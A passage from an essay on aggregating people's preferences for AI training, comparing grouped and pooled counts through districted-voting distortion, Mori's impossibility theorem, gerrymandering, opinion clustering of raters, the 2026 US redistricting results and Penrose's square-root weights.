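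All this evidence comes from elections, and an AI system would face different patterns of opinion. Elections may stay close partly because two large parties compete for the same voters. Opinion on how an AI system should answer a question could split 80 to 20, and an inversion would then require supporters to be spread much more unevenly across districts. The risk of an inversion is highest on questions that divide people almost evenly.

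### How much welfare a grouped count can lose

An inversion might barely affect people's welfare or leave most of them much worse off. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, measured this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio that Gölz and colleagues applied to RLHF. In their model, each person divides a total value of 1 among m options, and an option's welfare is the sum of the values people give it. Each of k districts chooses a winner by the same voting rule, and the option whose districts have the most combined weight wins overall.

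The analysis focused on two voting rules. Range voting adds up everyone's values for each option and picks the one with the highest total. In a single pool, it always picks the best option, so its distortion is 1. Plurality voting counts only each person's first choice and picks the option with the most.

One of their examples has seven voters in three districts, with each district weighted by its number of voters.

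| Voters | District | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 (each) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 5 (each) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 (each) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total for all seven | | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A pooled range vote picks a. When districts are counted first, c wins, although it has the lowest total welfare. In District 1, c beats a by 1.2 to 1.1 and takes the district's weight of 3, while a and b each win a district with a weight of 2. The lead of 0.1 in District 1 decides the result, even though a leads c by 2.5 across all seven voters and has about 2.8 times its total welfare.

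For k districts of equal size and weight, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved these limits on the loss:

| Voting rule | Distortion in a single pool | Distortion with k equal districts |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 1 + mk/2 |
| Plurality voting | grows in proportion to m² | 1 + 3m²k/4 |

The range voting limit follows from what an option needs to win. Suppose there are n people, and the overall winner, a, wins one district. Its average value there must be at least 1/m, or some other option would have beaten it. Its welfare is therefore at least n/(mk). Now consider the best option, b:

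- In a's district, b has no more welfare than a.
- In the one district b can win without overtaking a, everyone might value it at 1, which gives it n/k.
- In each of the other k − 2 districts, some third option has at least as much welfare as b. People's values add up to 1, so b has at most half of n/k.

The amounts from the last two items total n/2. Dividing this by a's minimum of n/(mk) gives mk/2, and the welfare in a's own district adds at most 1 to the ratio. If a wins more districts, the same reasoning gives a limit that is no worse.

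Distortion reaches this limit in an example with four options and three districts of 100 people. Everyone in District 1 values all four options at about 0.25, with option a very slightly ahead. Everyone in District 2 values option b at 1. Everyone in District 3 values options b and c at about 0.5, with c very slightly ahead. Options a, b and c win one district each, and the tie-break happens to choose option a. The welfare of option a is about 25 and that of option b is about 25 + 100 + 50 = 175, so the distortion is 7. People in District 1 hardly care which option wins and people in District 2 care a great deal, but the two districts' choices count equally.

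With four options and three districts, the limit for plurality voting is 37. An option can win a district with only a quarter of the first choices, and its supporters may value it at only 0.25. Another option, b, can lose a district despite an average value there of up to 0.75, because people who rank it second can value it almost as highly as their favourite.

These limits apply to populations built to make the loss as large as possible, so they are a poor guide to ordinary losses. The example requires an unlucky tie-break and a different winner in every district, and therefore more options than districts. The model also assumes that researchers can compare the strength of people's preferences by giving everyone the same total value to divide. AI training based on comparisons would not match range voting's distortion of 1 even in a single pool.

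Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues measured more typical losses using Jester, a collection of about 70,000 people's ratings of jokes. In each of 1,000 simulations, they chose 100 people at random, divided them into districts, and used their ratings of the eight most-rated jokes. When people were assigned to districts at random, the distortion of plurality voting was only 3.71 per cent higher with five districts than with a single pool, and 6.44 per cent higher with 25.

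They then divided each set of people at random 100 times and kept the worst division. With five equally weighted districts, distortion in these worst cases averaged 4.60 for range voting and 4.81 for plurality, compared with 1 and 1.05 in a single pool. Most divisions did little harm, but the worst did a great deal, which gives whoever draws the boundaries considerable power. The small losses from random districts may not carry over to countries or opinion clusters, whose members tend to agree with one another more than people grouped at random do.

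Drawing better boundaries cannot always prevent the loss of welfare. Suppose 12 people fall into four types of three. Each type has its own favourite answer, which only its members value, at 0.78 each, and everyone values a shared compromise at 0.22. The compromise has a total welfare of 2.64, and each favourite has 2.34, so range voting in a single pool picks the compromise. If the 12 people are instead split into two groups of six, each group contains at least two people of the same type, and their favourite scores at least 1.56 there. The compromise scores 1.32 and loses in both groups, however the people are divided. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every number of equal districts from two upwards.

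### A condition for results that do not depend on boundaries

If a grouped count gave the same result however people were divided, nobody could gain by redrawing the boundaries. The economist Christopher Chambers proposed this as a formal condition in 2008 and called it representative consistency. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, applied it to rules that combine many people's rankings into one.

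A rule is representatively consistent if counting by group always gives the same result as counting everyone's original rankings directly, whatever people's preferences are and however the designer divides them into groups. To count by group, the designer uses the rule to produce a ranking for each group, replaces every member's ranking with the group's, and applies the same rule to the whole population. The ranking of a group of 40 people therefore counts 40 times.

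Averages of numbers pass a similar test. In Map C, X's shares of the five groups average 60 per cent, which is also X's share of all the people, although Y wins on the groups' majority verdicts. The two figures match because each group passes on X's full share, including the margin.

Chambers studied elections in which each person votes for one option and the rule selects one option. Mori reports Chambers's result for rules that are representatively consistent, treat all voters alike, and respect a unanimous vote. The outcome then depends only on which options received at least one vote, and a fixed order of priority settles any conflict between them, so if X has priority over Y, one vote for X defeats a million votes for Y.

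### Mori's impossibility theorem

Mori asks for rules that meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Representative consistency: dividing people into groups never changes the result.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Anonymity, as in May's theorem: the rule treats all people alike.
- Neutrality, also as in May's theorem: the rule treats all options alike.

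He proves that no rule satisfies all four when there are at least four options, assuming that the rule must work for populations of any finite size and that people may rank options as tied. The impossibility begins at three options if people can also compare gambles, such as a certain second choice against an even chance of their first or last. These comparisons show how strongly someone prefers one option to another relative to their other preferences, but not whether one person cares more than another.

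The Borda count meets every condition except representative consistency. Mori demonstrates this with three people and three options, x, y and z. In his version of the count, each person gives an option one point for every option, including itself, that they rank no higher than it. Ann ranks x first, with y and z tied. Ben is indifferent among all three. Cat ranks y first, with x and z tied.

| | x | y | z |
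|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pooled total | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In a pooled count, x and y tie for first. If the designer groups Ann with Ben and leaves Cat on her own, Ann and Ben together give x 6 points and y and z 5 each, so their group ranks x first, with y and z tied. This is Ann's ranking, and it now counts for Ben too.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
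| Ann, with the group's ranking | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, with the group's ranking | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Grouped total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

With this grouping, x wins. If the designer groups Ben with Cat instead, y wins by the same margin, though nobody's preferences have changed. The grouped count turns Ben's indifference into support for whichever option his groupmate prefers. This happens even though each group reports a complete ranking, which is more than most districts report.

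Some rules meet all four conditions if there are fewer options, but they are of little practical use. With two options, the only such rule follows the population when it is unanimous and otherwise declares a tie, even if the split is 999 to 1. With three options, the only two such rules also ignore how many people hold each view. One puts every option that is anybody's favourite in joint first place, then repeats this with the rest. The other builds the ranking in the same way from the bottom.

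Giving up one of the other conditions also has serious drawbacks. A rule that always declares all options equal satisfies every condition except weak Pareto. Without anonymity, a dictatorship meets the remaining conditions, because the dictator's ranking prevails within their group and again at the second stage. Without neutrality, a designer can give one option priority. With two options, Mori compares this to protecting the status quo, which stays in place if even one person prefers it.

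When an AI system ranks four or more possible responses, no grouped count can satisfy all four of the theorem's conditions. If the count treats people and responses equally and follows unanimous preferences, some division of some population will change its result. The theorem does not estimate how often this happens or how large the change is. A designer might accept the risk if there is only one plausible way to divide people.

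The Borda count fails representative consistency whether or not the designer uses groups, but the failure has no effect on a pooled count, because everyone is counted directly instead of in groups first.

Groups could also report numbers that the designer can add up, such as the total value their members place on each response. Mori's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the strength of different people's preferences cannot be compared. If it can be compared, the groups' totals add up to the same sum wherever the boundaries are drawn. This is a pooled count with subtotals, just as officials can report a national popular vote state by state without changing the winner.

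## Drawing the groups

A designer who chooses a grouped count has to decide what the members of a group should have in common and who will sort people into groups. In elections, people are usually grouped by where they live, and the legislature usually draws the groups. Builders of AI systems can also group people by country, age, religion or survey answers, or at random, and they usually do the sorting themselves.

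### Packing and cracking

People who draw maps to gain an advantage use two techniques. Packing puts a bloc's supporters into a few groups, which they win by far more than they need. Cracking spreads supporters over many groups, where they fall short of a majority.

The 25 people split 15 to 10 between answers X and Y. Map A puts three X-supporters in each of the five groups. This cracks the Y bloc, which has only two members in each group and loses everywhere. A mapmaker working for Y cannot rely on cracking alone, because five groups with two X-supporters each would hold only 10 of the 15. Map C therefore packs nine X-supporters into two groups, five in one and four in the other, and cracks the other six by putting two in each of the remaining three groups.

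Cracking is risky for the side that does it. Map A gives X all five groups, but each by only one person. If one X-supporter in every group changes sides, X loses all five. Under Map B, where the groups have 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 X-supporters, X would still win three groups after losing one supporter in each. American commentators call a gerrymander that ends up helping the other side a "dummymander".

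If a bloc is a share p of the population, and the mapmaker gives it a share q of each group it is meant to win, it can win at most p/q of the groups. A bloc with half the people can have 51 per cent support in up to 98 per cent of the groups, or 60 per cent support in up to 83 per cent. The bloc wins more groups under the first plan, but a swing of just over one percentage point against it would lose them all.

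### The size of the units

Geographers call the general difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. When researchers summarise individuals by area, their results depend on the size and boundaries of the areas. Only the boundaries differ between maps A, B and C, but changing only the size can also reverse a result.

Suppose six towns of equal population lie along a road, and X's support in them is 55, 10, 55, 10, 55 and 55 per cent. If each town has one vote, X wins by four to two. An official then merges neighbouring towns in pairs to form three counties, without drawing any new boundaries. X's support in the counties is 32.5, 32.5 and 55 per cent, so Y wins by two to one. Y would also win a pooled count, by 60 per cent to 40.

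In a 1979 study, the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor regrouped Iowa's 99 counties into larger areas. The correlation between the share of older people and the share of Republican votes ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the grouping.

A designer can run the same check on an AI system by calculating the result under several plausible groupings. If one answer wins under nearly all of them, the choice of boundaries matters little for that question. Formal tests of a map's fairness extend this idea to thousands of alternative maps.

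### Territory and uneven settlement

Districts group people who share a place, and with it a water supply, a police force and a local economy. Assigning someone to a district takes only an address, though a developer may not have a reliable one for a user. The case for districts is weaker when the question is how a chatbot should discuss religion, because neighbours may have little in common on that subject.

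Territorial districts have another weakness. They can pack one party's supporters together even if no mapmaker intends it. Suppose a state with five equal districts splits evenly between two parties, and one party's supporters are concentrated in the largest city. That party gets 80 per cent of the vote in the city's district and 42.5 per cent in each of the other four, so it has half the votes overall but wins only one of the five seats.

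The political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden studied this effect in Florida using the 2000 presidential election, when the state's vote was almost exactly tied. They had a computer build compact, connected districts from local results, without instructing it to favour a party. In an early version of the study, Republicans could expect to win about 59 per cent of the districts with 50 per cent of the vote. Democrats were concentrated in cities, while many suburban and rural districts leaned moderately Republican. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013), Chen and Rodden reported a similar pattern in other states with concentrated Democratic voters.

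The direction of the bias depends on where each party's supporters live, so it can shift as people move or change their minds. The bias remains even when the mapmaker means to be fair. An AI system that counts by country could have the same problem if one answer has overwhelming support in a few countries and slightly less than half in the rest.

### Countries and the Moral Machine's three clusters

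Countries are convenient groups for a global AI system. Their citizens live under the same laws, and most surveys record where people live. But an answer with 45 per cent support in every country would win none of them. (Whether a small country should count as much as a large one is a question of weighting.)

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues grouped countries using data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should save. They described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by nine numbers, which measured how strongly its respondents favoured, for instance, the young over the old, humans over pets, or more people over fewer. A clustering program then merged the countries with the most similar numbers, step by step, into larger groups.

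The researchers described three clusters of countries. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and the preference for saving humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster. All three had about the same moderate preference for saving people crossing legally.

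The clusters differ mostly in how strongly they hold their preferences. If a majority in every cluster prefers to save the young, and each of the three clusters gets one vote, all three will vote the same way and the count won't show the differences the researchers found. Those differences would affect an AI system only if each cluster also reported how strongly it held its preference, or if the system behaved differently in each region.

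Stopping the merging earlier would also have left more than three clusters, and describing countries by something other than these nine preferences could have grouped them differently. The number of respondents per country ranged from just over 100 to nearly 450,000, so some countries' positions were far less certain than others'. The visitors had chosen to take part and were not a representative sample of their countries.

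### Demographic categories

Grouping by sex, age, race or religion can give a voice to people who share experiences but live far apart. But it requires personal information that many people would rather not give, and laws in some places restrict the use of that information. The categories also overlap, so the designer has to choose between them. A Catholic woman over 60 who lives in the countryside could belong to four groups. Making a separate group for each combination avoids this choice, but the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, four age bands, five regions and six religious groups make 240 combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people would have an average of about four in each.

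Members of a category can also disagree, so a designer needs evidence that they tend to want the same answers before treating the category as a voting group.

American courts have long dealt with this question in cases about race. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, states sometimes had to draw districts in which a racial minority made up most of the voters. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) sets out the test the Supreme Court adopted in 1986. Challengers to a map had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to be a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that the white majority usually voted together to defeat the minority's preferred candidates. They then had to show, from all the circumstances, that the political process was not equally open to the minority.

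The designer of an AI system could use these conditions, apart from compactness, to identify a minority that would gain from a group of its own because its members agree with one another and would otherwise keep losing. But if the designer concentrates those members too heavily in one group, which is known as packing, they win that group by a wide margin and have less influence in the others.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026 made such claims much harder to win. Louisiana's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge found that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a new map with a second majority-Black district. Other voters challenged the new map, and the justices ruled six to three that the Act had not required the second district and that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

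Challengers now need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination. Any alternative map they offer must be drawn without using race and must meet the state's other legitimate aims, including its political ones. They must also show that something other than party loyalty helps explain voting along racial lines. The majority reasoned that every voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, and that a minority voter is entitled only to whatever chance results from the state's permissible criteria.

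Since 2019, federal courts have refused to hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, and in many southern states race and party are closely correlated. The Congressional Research Service reports that Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that a state accused of diluting minority votes "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander". Similarly, an AI company that promised not to group people by religion could get nearly the same groups from their answers about prayer, diet and marriage.

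### Groups drawn by lot

Assigning people to groups at random requires no personal data except a list of participants. In *The Concept of Constituency* (2005), the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld makes a case for doing this in elections. On reaching voting age, each American citizen would join one of 435 national constituencies, chosen at random, and stay in it for life.

Rehfeld argues that if a legislature's job is to make law for the whole nation, there is little reason for its members to answer to one locality. A random constituency would contain the same mix of people as the country, so its representative would have to appeal to that mix and could not win by steering public money to one area. Because membership is permanent, the same people could judge a representative's promises years later. Politicians would have no boundaries to redraw. Rehfeld treats this arrangement as a starting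 point that designers can depart from if they can justify it.

One practical objection is that people scattered across a continent cannot easily meet their representative or organise together, and a flooded town has no legislator whose job is to speak for it. The objection matters less for an AI system that needs only a verdict from each group, since their members never have to meet.

A more serious objection follows from the mathematics. If a bloc has a share p of the population, its share of a random group of s people typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/s). As groups grow, that difference shrinks, and each group comes to resemble the whole population. For a group with an odd number of members, the bloc's chance of winning is approximately

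Φ((p − ½) · √s / √(p(1 − p)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The table shows the share of groups that a bloc can expect to win.

| People in each group | Bloc with 51% | Bloc with 52% | Bloc with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 58% | 85% |
| 101 | 58% | 66% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 10,001 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

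With 435 random constituencies of 400,000 voters each, a party with 50.1 per cent of the vote would win about 390 seats, and a party with 51 per cent would win all of them. A legislature chosen this way could end up with no opposition. Defenders could propose changing the voting rule inside each constituency or electing several members from each, but random assignment alone does not protect minorities.

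If an AI system must give one answer, its designer might as well use a single pool instead of large random groups. If the system varies its answers in proportion to the number of groups each answer won, random groups exaggerate the majority's share. With 101 people in each group, an answer favoured by 60 per cent of the population would be given 98 per cent of the time.

Chance affects the result more when random groups are small. There are 3,268,760 ways to place the 15 X-supporters among the 25 places in five groups of five, and Y wins in 115,000 of them, or 3.5 per cent.

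| Groups won by X | Share of all arrangements |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 46.8% |
| 3 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 3.5% |

A single random draw would therefore rarely produce a map like C. But a designer who secretly repeated the draw until Y won would need about 28 attempts on average. To prevent this, the designer can announce the list of participants and the method beforehand, then take the random numbers from a public source that nobody controls.

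### Opinion clusters learned from data

A developer can also group people by their judgements. These groups, called opinion clusters, contain people who answer alike, regardless of where they live or how old they are. Forming them requires several judgements from each person, linked together in a record. The consultation platform Polis forms groups this way from votes on short statements.

When the data consist of comparisons between AI responses, a common method is to fit several reward models at once. The developer chooses a number of clusters, K, and gives each a reward model with different starting values. A program then repeats two steps. It estimates how likely each person is to belong to each cluster, based on how well that cluster's reward model predicts their choices. It then refits every reward model, with more weight on the people who probably belong to its cluster. In the first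 step, the probability that a person belongs to cluster k is proportional to

π_k · the product, over the person's comparisons, of σ(r_k(winner) − r_k(loser))

Here π_k is the estimated share of people in cluster k, r_k is its reward model, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

Suppose two clusters are of equal size. The first cluster's model gives each of a person's actual choices a probability of 0.8, and the second's gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability that the person belongs to the first cluster is 62 per cent after one comparison, 80 per cent after three and 99 per cent after ten. A dataset with one or two comparisons per person therefore leaves most people's membership uncertain.

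Recent methods make group membership less strict. *PAL* (2025), by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, treats each person's preferences as a blend of a fixed number of shared prototypes. *MiCRo* (2025), by Shen and colleagues, combines several reward models and weights them by context, so different models can dominate for different prompts. Both methods aim to predict or serve varied preferences, and neither requires the clusters to vote. A designer who wanted each cluster to vote would have to assign each person with blended preferences to one cluster or split that person's vote.

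Gopinadh and colleagues fitted three clusters to a simulation that contained three groups of raters, so three was the correct number. Real populations have no predetermined number of groups.

### Cluster settings as district lines

The number of clusters and the features a developer uses to form them can decide the result of a grouped count. Suppose the 25 people fall into five small clusters of like-minded people.

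| Set | People | X-supporters | Y-supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| S | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| T | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the developer asks for five clusters, each set has one vote. With three, the program has to merge some sets, and which ones depends on the questions. Q might be close to R and S close to T on questions about writing style, while P might be close to S and R close to T on questions about religion.

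| Clusters | Won by X | Won by Y | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S, T | 2 | 3 | Y |
| P, Q with R, S with T | 2 | 1 | X |
| P with S, Q, R with T | 1 | 2 | Y |

Going from five clusters to three makes the groups fewer and larger, like merging towns into counties. Changing the questions moves people between groups while the number of groups stays the same, like redrawing district lines. Even with the same questions, a developer can shift the clusters by giving some answers more weight. Asking about one subject in ten slightly different ways has a similar effect.

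Clustering also packs people by design, since it groups those who agree. A bloc's success depends on how many clusters its supporters form. In the first row, the Y-supporters win because they are spread over three clusters, while most X-supporters are in P. A bloc whose members agree about everything may get only one vote, fewer than a smaller bloc whose members differ on other matters.

Developers can use statistical methods to choose K, the number of clusters, such as testing how well different values predict new judgements. These methods can rule out clusters that only reflect noise, but they do not measure whether the clusters give a fair result, and several values of K may predict almost equally well. As with Baum's other design decisions, someone must choose the features and K before the program can find any groups.

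### Who draws the boundaries

In the United States, the people who draw district lines have often stood to gain from them. In 2016, Republicans won 53.3 per cent of North Carolina's vote for the House of Representatives and 10 of its 13 seats. David Lewis, who helped lead the redistricting, had said openly that he drew the map on the belief that "electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats". A developer with strong convictions about an AI system's values could reason in the same way when drawing groups.

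Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, compared House maps from 2002 to 2024 by who drew them. Maps drawn by legislatures under one party's control generally departed further from proportional results than maps drawn by courts, non-partisan authorities or divided governments. This is a correlation, and states where one party draws the maps may differ from the others in ways that also affect the results. Florida's simulated districts show that a neutral mapmaker can also produce a lopsided map.

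States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In July 2025, President Trump urged Texas Republicans to do so early, to help the party keep its narrow House majority. California's Democrats responded with their own map, and more states followed. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) lists nine states with new districts for the November 2026 election. About one in ten potential voters nationwide were in a different district than in 2024.

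| State | Who drew or imposed the map | Seats it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican legislature | 5 Republican |
| Florida | Republican state leaders | 4 Republican |
| Ohio | Commission made up mainly of Republicans | 2 Republican |
| Alabama, Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee | Republican legislatures | 1 Republican each |
| California | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval | 5 Democratic |
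| Utah | State court | 1 Democratic |

Not all of these maps began with Trump's request. Cameron (2026) explains in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Ohio's constitution required a new map and that Utah's map followed a successful lawsuit. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee acted after the *Callais* ruling.

Courts and legislators stopped several other attempts. ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026) reports that Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a voter-approved map that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. In Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland, new maps passed the lower house but failed in the state senate. Missouri's Republicans used a new map in the August primary, but the courts barred it from the November election, and voters then rejected it.

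### What the new maps achieved

Democrats won 56 per cent of the House vote in November 2026, and Republicans 42 per cent. According to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026), updated on 22 November, Democrats would have 260 of the 435 seats if they held their leads in the undecided races. That is just under 60 per cent of the seats, for about 57 per cent of the votes cast for the two main parties. The districts and the national vote therefore favoured the same party. If people had voted the same way in random constituencies like Rehfeld's, Democrats would have won all 435 seats.

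Republicans won few of the seats they had redrawn for themselves. In Texas, they hoped to go from 25 seats to 30 but ended up with 24, according to CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*. They won only one of the five districts they had tried to flip. NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) reports that a Democrat also held North Carolina's 1st District, which Trump would have won by nearly 12 points in 2024 under the new lines. In Tennessee, a Republican narrowly won the redrawn 9th District.

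Republican mapmakers relied on the 2024 results when they redrew districts to gain seats. Trump would have won over 54 per cent of the vote in all but one of those districts, according to Boston 25 News (*Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*). That is normally a fairly safe margin, but many voters, including Latino voters in South Texas, turned against the party. The mapmakers had spread its supporters across more districts than it could hold after such a swing.

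Redrawing may still have gained Republicans seats overall. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) estimates that they won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida and a possible loss in North Carolina. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* calls Texas a dummymander because the party made no gain on the seats it already held. Comparing the results with what the old maps would probably have produced is a better way to judge a map, because a party can lose seats in a bad year and still lose fewer than it would have otherwise. But that comparison relies on estimating how people would have voted in districts that no longer existed, perhaps with different candidates.

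If all nine maps had worked as intended, Republicans would have gained a net nine seats. That would have changed control of the House only in a close election, where Democrats would have won between 218 and 226 seats under the old maps. Their lead in 2026 was far too large for that to happen.

### The developer as mapmaker

A state legislature redraws its map in public, has to give districts equal populations, and can lose in court or at a referendum. A developer who clusters users faces none of these constraints unless a law, a contract or its own rules impose them. The developer may also have an advantage over the Texas mapmakers, who had to guess how people would vote more than a year later. If the judgements are already in the dataset, the developer can calculate the result of any grouping before choosing one.

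A developer can therefore commit to the basis for grouping, the features and the method for choosing K before collecting anyone's judgements on the disputed question. An outside body could make those choices instead, without access to the answers. Clusters need some data, but the developer can form them from one set of questions and use them to decide another. These precautions prevent the developer from picking a grouping because of its result, although someone who knows the population well may still predict which bloc a grouping will favour.

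## Weighting the groups

When groups differ in size, the designer of a grouped count also has to decide how much weight to give each group's verdict. Every group could have one vote, or a weight proportional to its population. Degressive proportionality lies between the two, giving a larger group more weight than a smaller one but less weight per member. For example, if groups are weighted by the square root of their population, a group with four times as many people gets twice the weight.

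Suppose country A has 4 million people, countries B and C have 1 million each, and an answer needs more than half of the total weight to win.

| Rule | Weights of A, B and C | Weight needed | What A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per group | 1, 1, 1 | more than 1.5 | B or C |
| Square root | 2, 1, 1 | more than 2 | B or C |
| Population | 4, 1, 1 | more than 3 | no ally |

Under population weights, A decides every question. With one vote each, B and C together can overrule A, although they have only a third of the people. Under square-root weights, A needs an ally to win, but B and C together can only tie with it, so the designer needs a way to break ties.

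### Penrose's square-root rule

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946, during debates about how countries should vote in the United Nations. He wanted every citizen to have the same influence, which he measured as the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome.

A voter decides a group's verdict only if everyone else in the group splits evenly. Suppose the group has n members, where n is odd, and each chooses between X and Y by tossing a fair coin. If k is half of the other n − 1 voters, the chance of an even split among them is

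(2k)! / (k! · k! · 2^(2k))

For large k, Stirling's formula replaces k! with √(2πk) · (k/e)^k. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving 1/√(πk). Since k is almost n/2, the chance is about √(2/(πn)). For five people, the exact figure is 37.5 per cent and the approximation gives 35.7 per cent. The chance is one in 1,253 for a million people and one in 2,507 for 4 million, so making a group four times as large halves each member's chance of deciding its verdict.

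A person's vote changes the overall result only if it decides their group's verdict and that verdict decides the result. If group A is four times the size of group B, a member of A has half the chance of deciding their group's verdict. To make up for this, A's verdict would have to decide the result twice as often as B's. In general, a group's chance of deciding the result should grow with the square root of its size.

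Giving A twice the weight does not quite achieve this. In the next table, a coin toss breaks ties, and a vote that creates or breaks a tie counts as half a decision.

| Rule | Chance that A decides | Chance that B decides | Chance for one person in A | Chance for one person in B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per group | 50% | 50% | 1 in 5,013 | 1 in 2,507 |
| Square root | 75% | 25% | 1 in 3,342 | 1 in 5,013 |
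| Population | 100% | 0% | 1 in 2,507 | 0 |

Under square-root weights, people in A still have one and a half times the influence of people in B or C. Power generally matches weight more closely when there are more groups. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) also recommends setting the quota, the share of total weight needed to win, at a calculated level so that countries' power in the Council of the European Union is in line with the square roots of their populations. Grimmett (2018) reviewed the case for such a quota in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* and concluded that politicians should choose the quota, informed by theory.

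Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) note in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that negotiators on the EU's voting rules, such as Poland's leaders in the talks on the Treaty of Lisbon, invoked Penrose when his rule suited their interests.

### When members of a group think alike

The square-root rule assumes that people form opinions as if by tossing coins, and critics object that they do not. Under this assumption, large groups split almost evenly. If the 4 million people in A each toss a coin, the winning side leads by only about 1,600 people on average. In B, which has 1 million people, the average lead is about 800. A's average lead is therefore about twice B's, even though A has four times as many people.

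Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, use this expected surplus as the weight. They proved that these weights maximise total expected welfare when there are two options and preferences in different countries are independent. In one of their examples, two countries have one person each and a third has three, and everyone chooses by coin toss. With population weights, the third country decides alone, and the option with fewer supporters wins in 6 of the 32 possible patterns of opinion. With one vote per country, this happens in 2.

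If people within a country share influences, the surplus is much larger. Suppose A, B and C each split 55 to 45, with each country as likely to favour X as Y. The surplus is then proportional to population, at 400,000 people in A and 100,000 in each of the others. A's surplus is larger than the other two combined, so if A always decides, the result always matches the pooled count.

Barberà and Jackson describe these possibilities with blocks of people who always agree, such as farmers or union members. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population. With blocks of 1 million people, Germany would have 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, compared with 1 for a country with a single block. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, weights should be proportional to population. Barberà and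 Jackson suspect that reality is somewhere between the two, since the smallest countries probably have fewer blocks than the largest, but more than one.

Even a slight shared leaning is enough to undermine the square-root rule in a large group. A theorem in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* sets the threshold at an average lead of around 1/√n of the group, where n is the group's size. For a million people, that is a tenth of a percentage point, or a split of 50.05 to 49.95. Square-root weights remain best when shared leanings are clearly weaker than this, but weights proportional to population are best when the leanings are clearly stronger and similar in strength across groups.

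Kurz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for choices along a scale, such as how cautious an AI system should be. In their model, each group supports the position of its median member, and the council adopts the weighted median of those positions. If everyone's views are independent, a large group's median is usually closer to the centre, where the council's decision tends to fall. The large group is therefore decisive more often even without extra weight, so square-root weights are enough to equalise influence. If views differ mainly between groups, large groups lose this advantage and need weights proportional to their populations. The published version, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017), calls the square-root result "fragile" for this reason.

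Countries' average views usually differ by far more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a designer who wants to give small countries extra weight in an AI system needs a stronger argument than equal influence.

### Extra weight for small states

The most familiar arguments come from federations. At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, large states wanted representation by population, while small states wanted an equal say. The Connecticut Compromise based the House of Representatives on population and gave each state two senators. A small state has little reason to join a union in which larger ones can always outvote it, and the same could be true of a small country asked to adopt a shared AI system. Supporters add that equal votes force large states to seek agreement with other states.

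The population gap between the largest and smallest states has since widened. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware at the 1790 census. In 2020, California had about 69 times as many as Wyoming.

| Body | Larger and smaller member | Population ratio | Ratio of votes | Ratio under square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | California, Wyoming | 69 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
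| US Electoral College | California, Wyoming | 69 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| European Parliament | Germany, Malta | about 145 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

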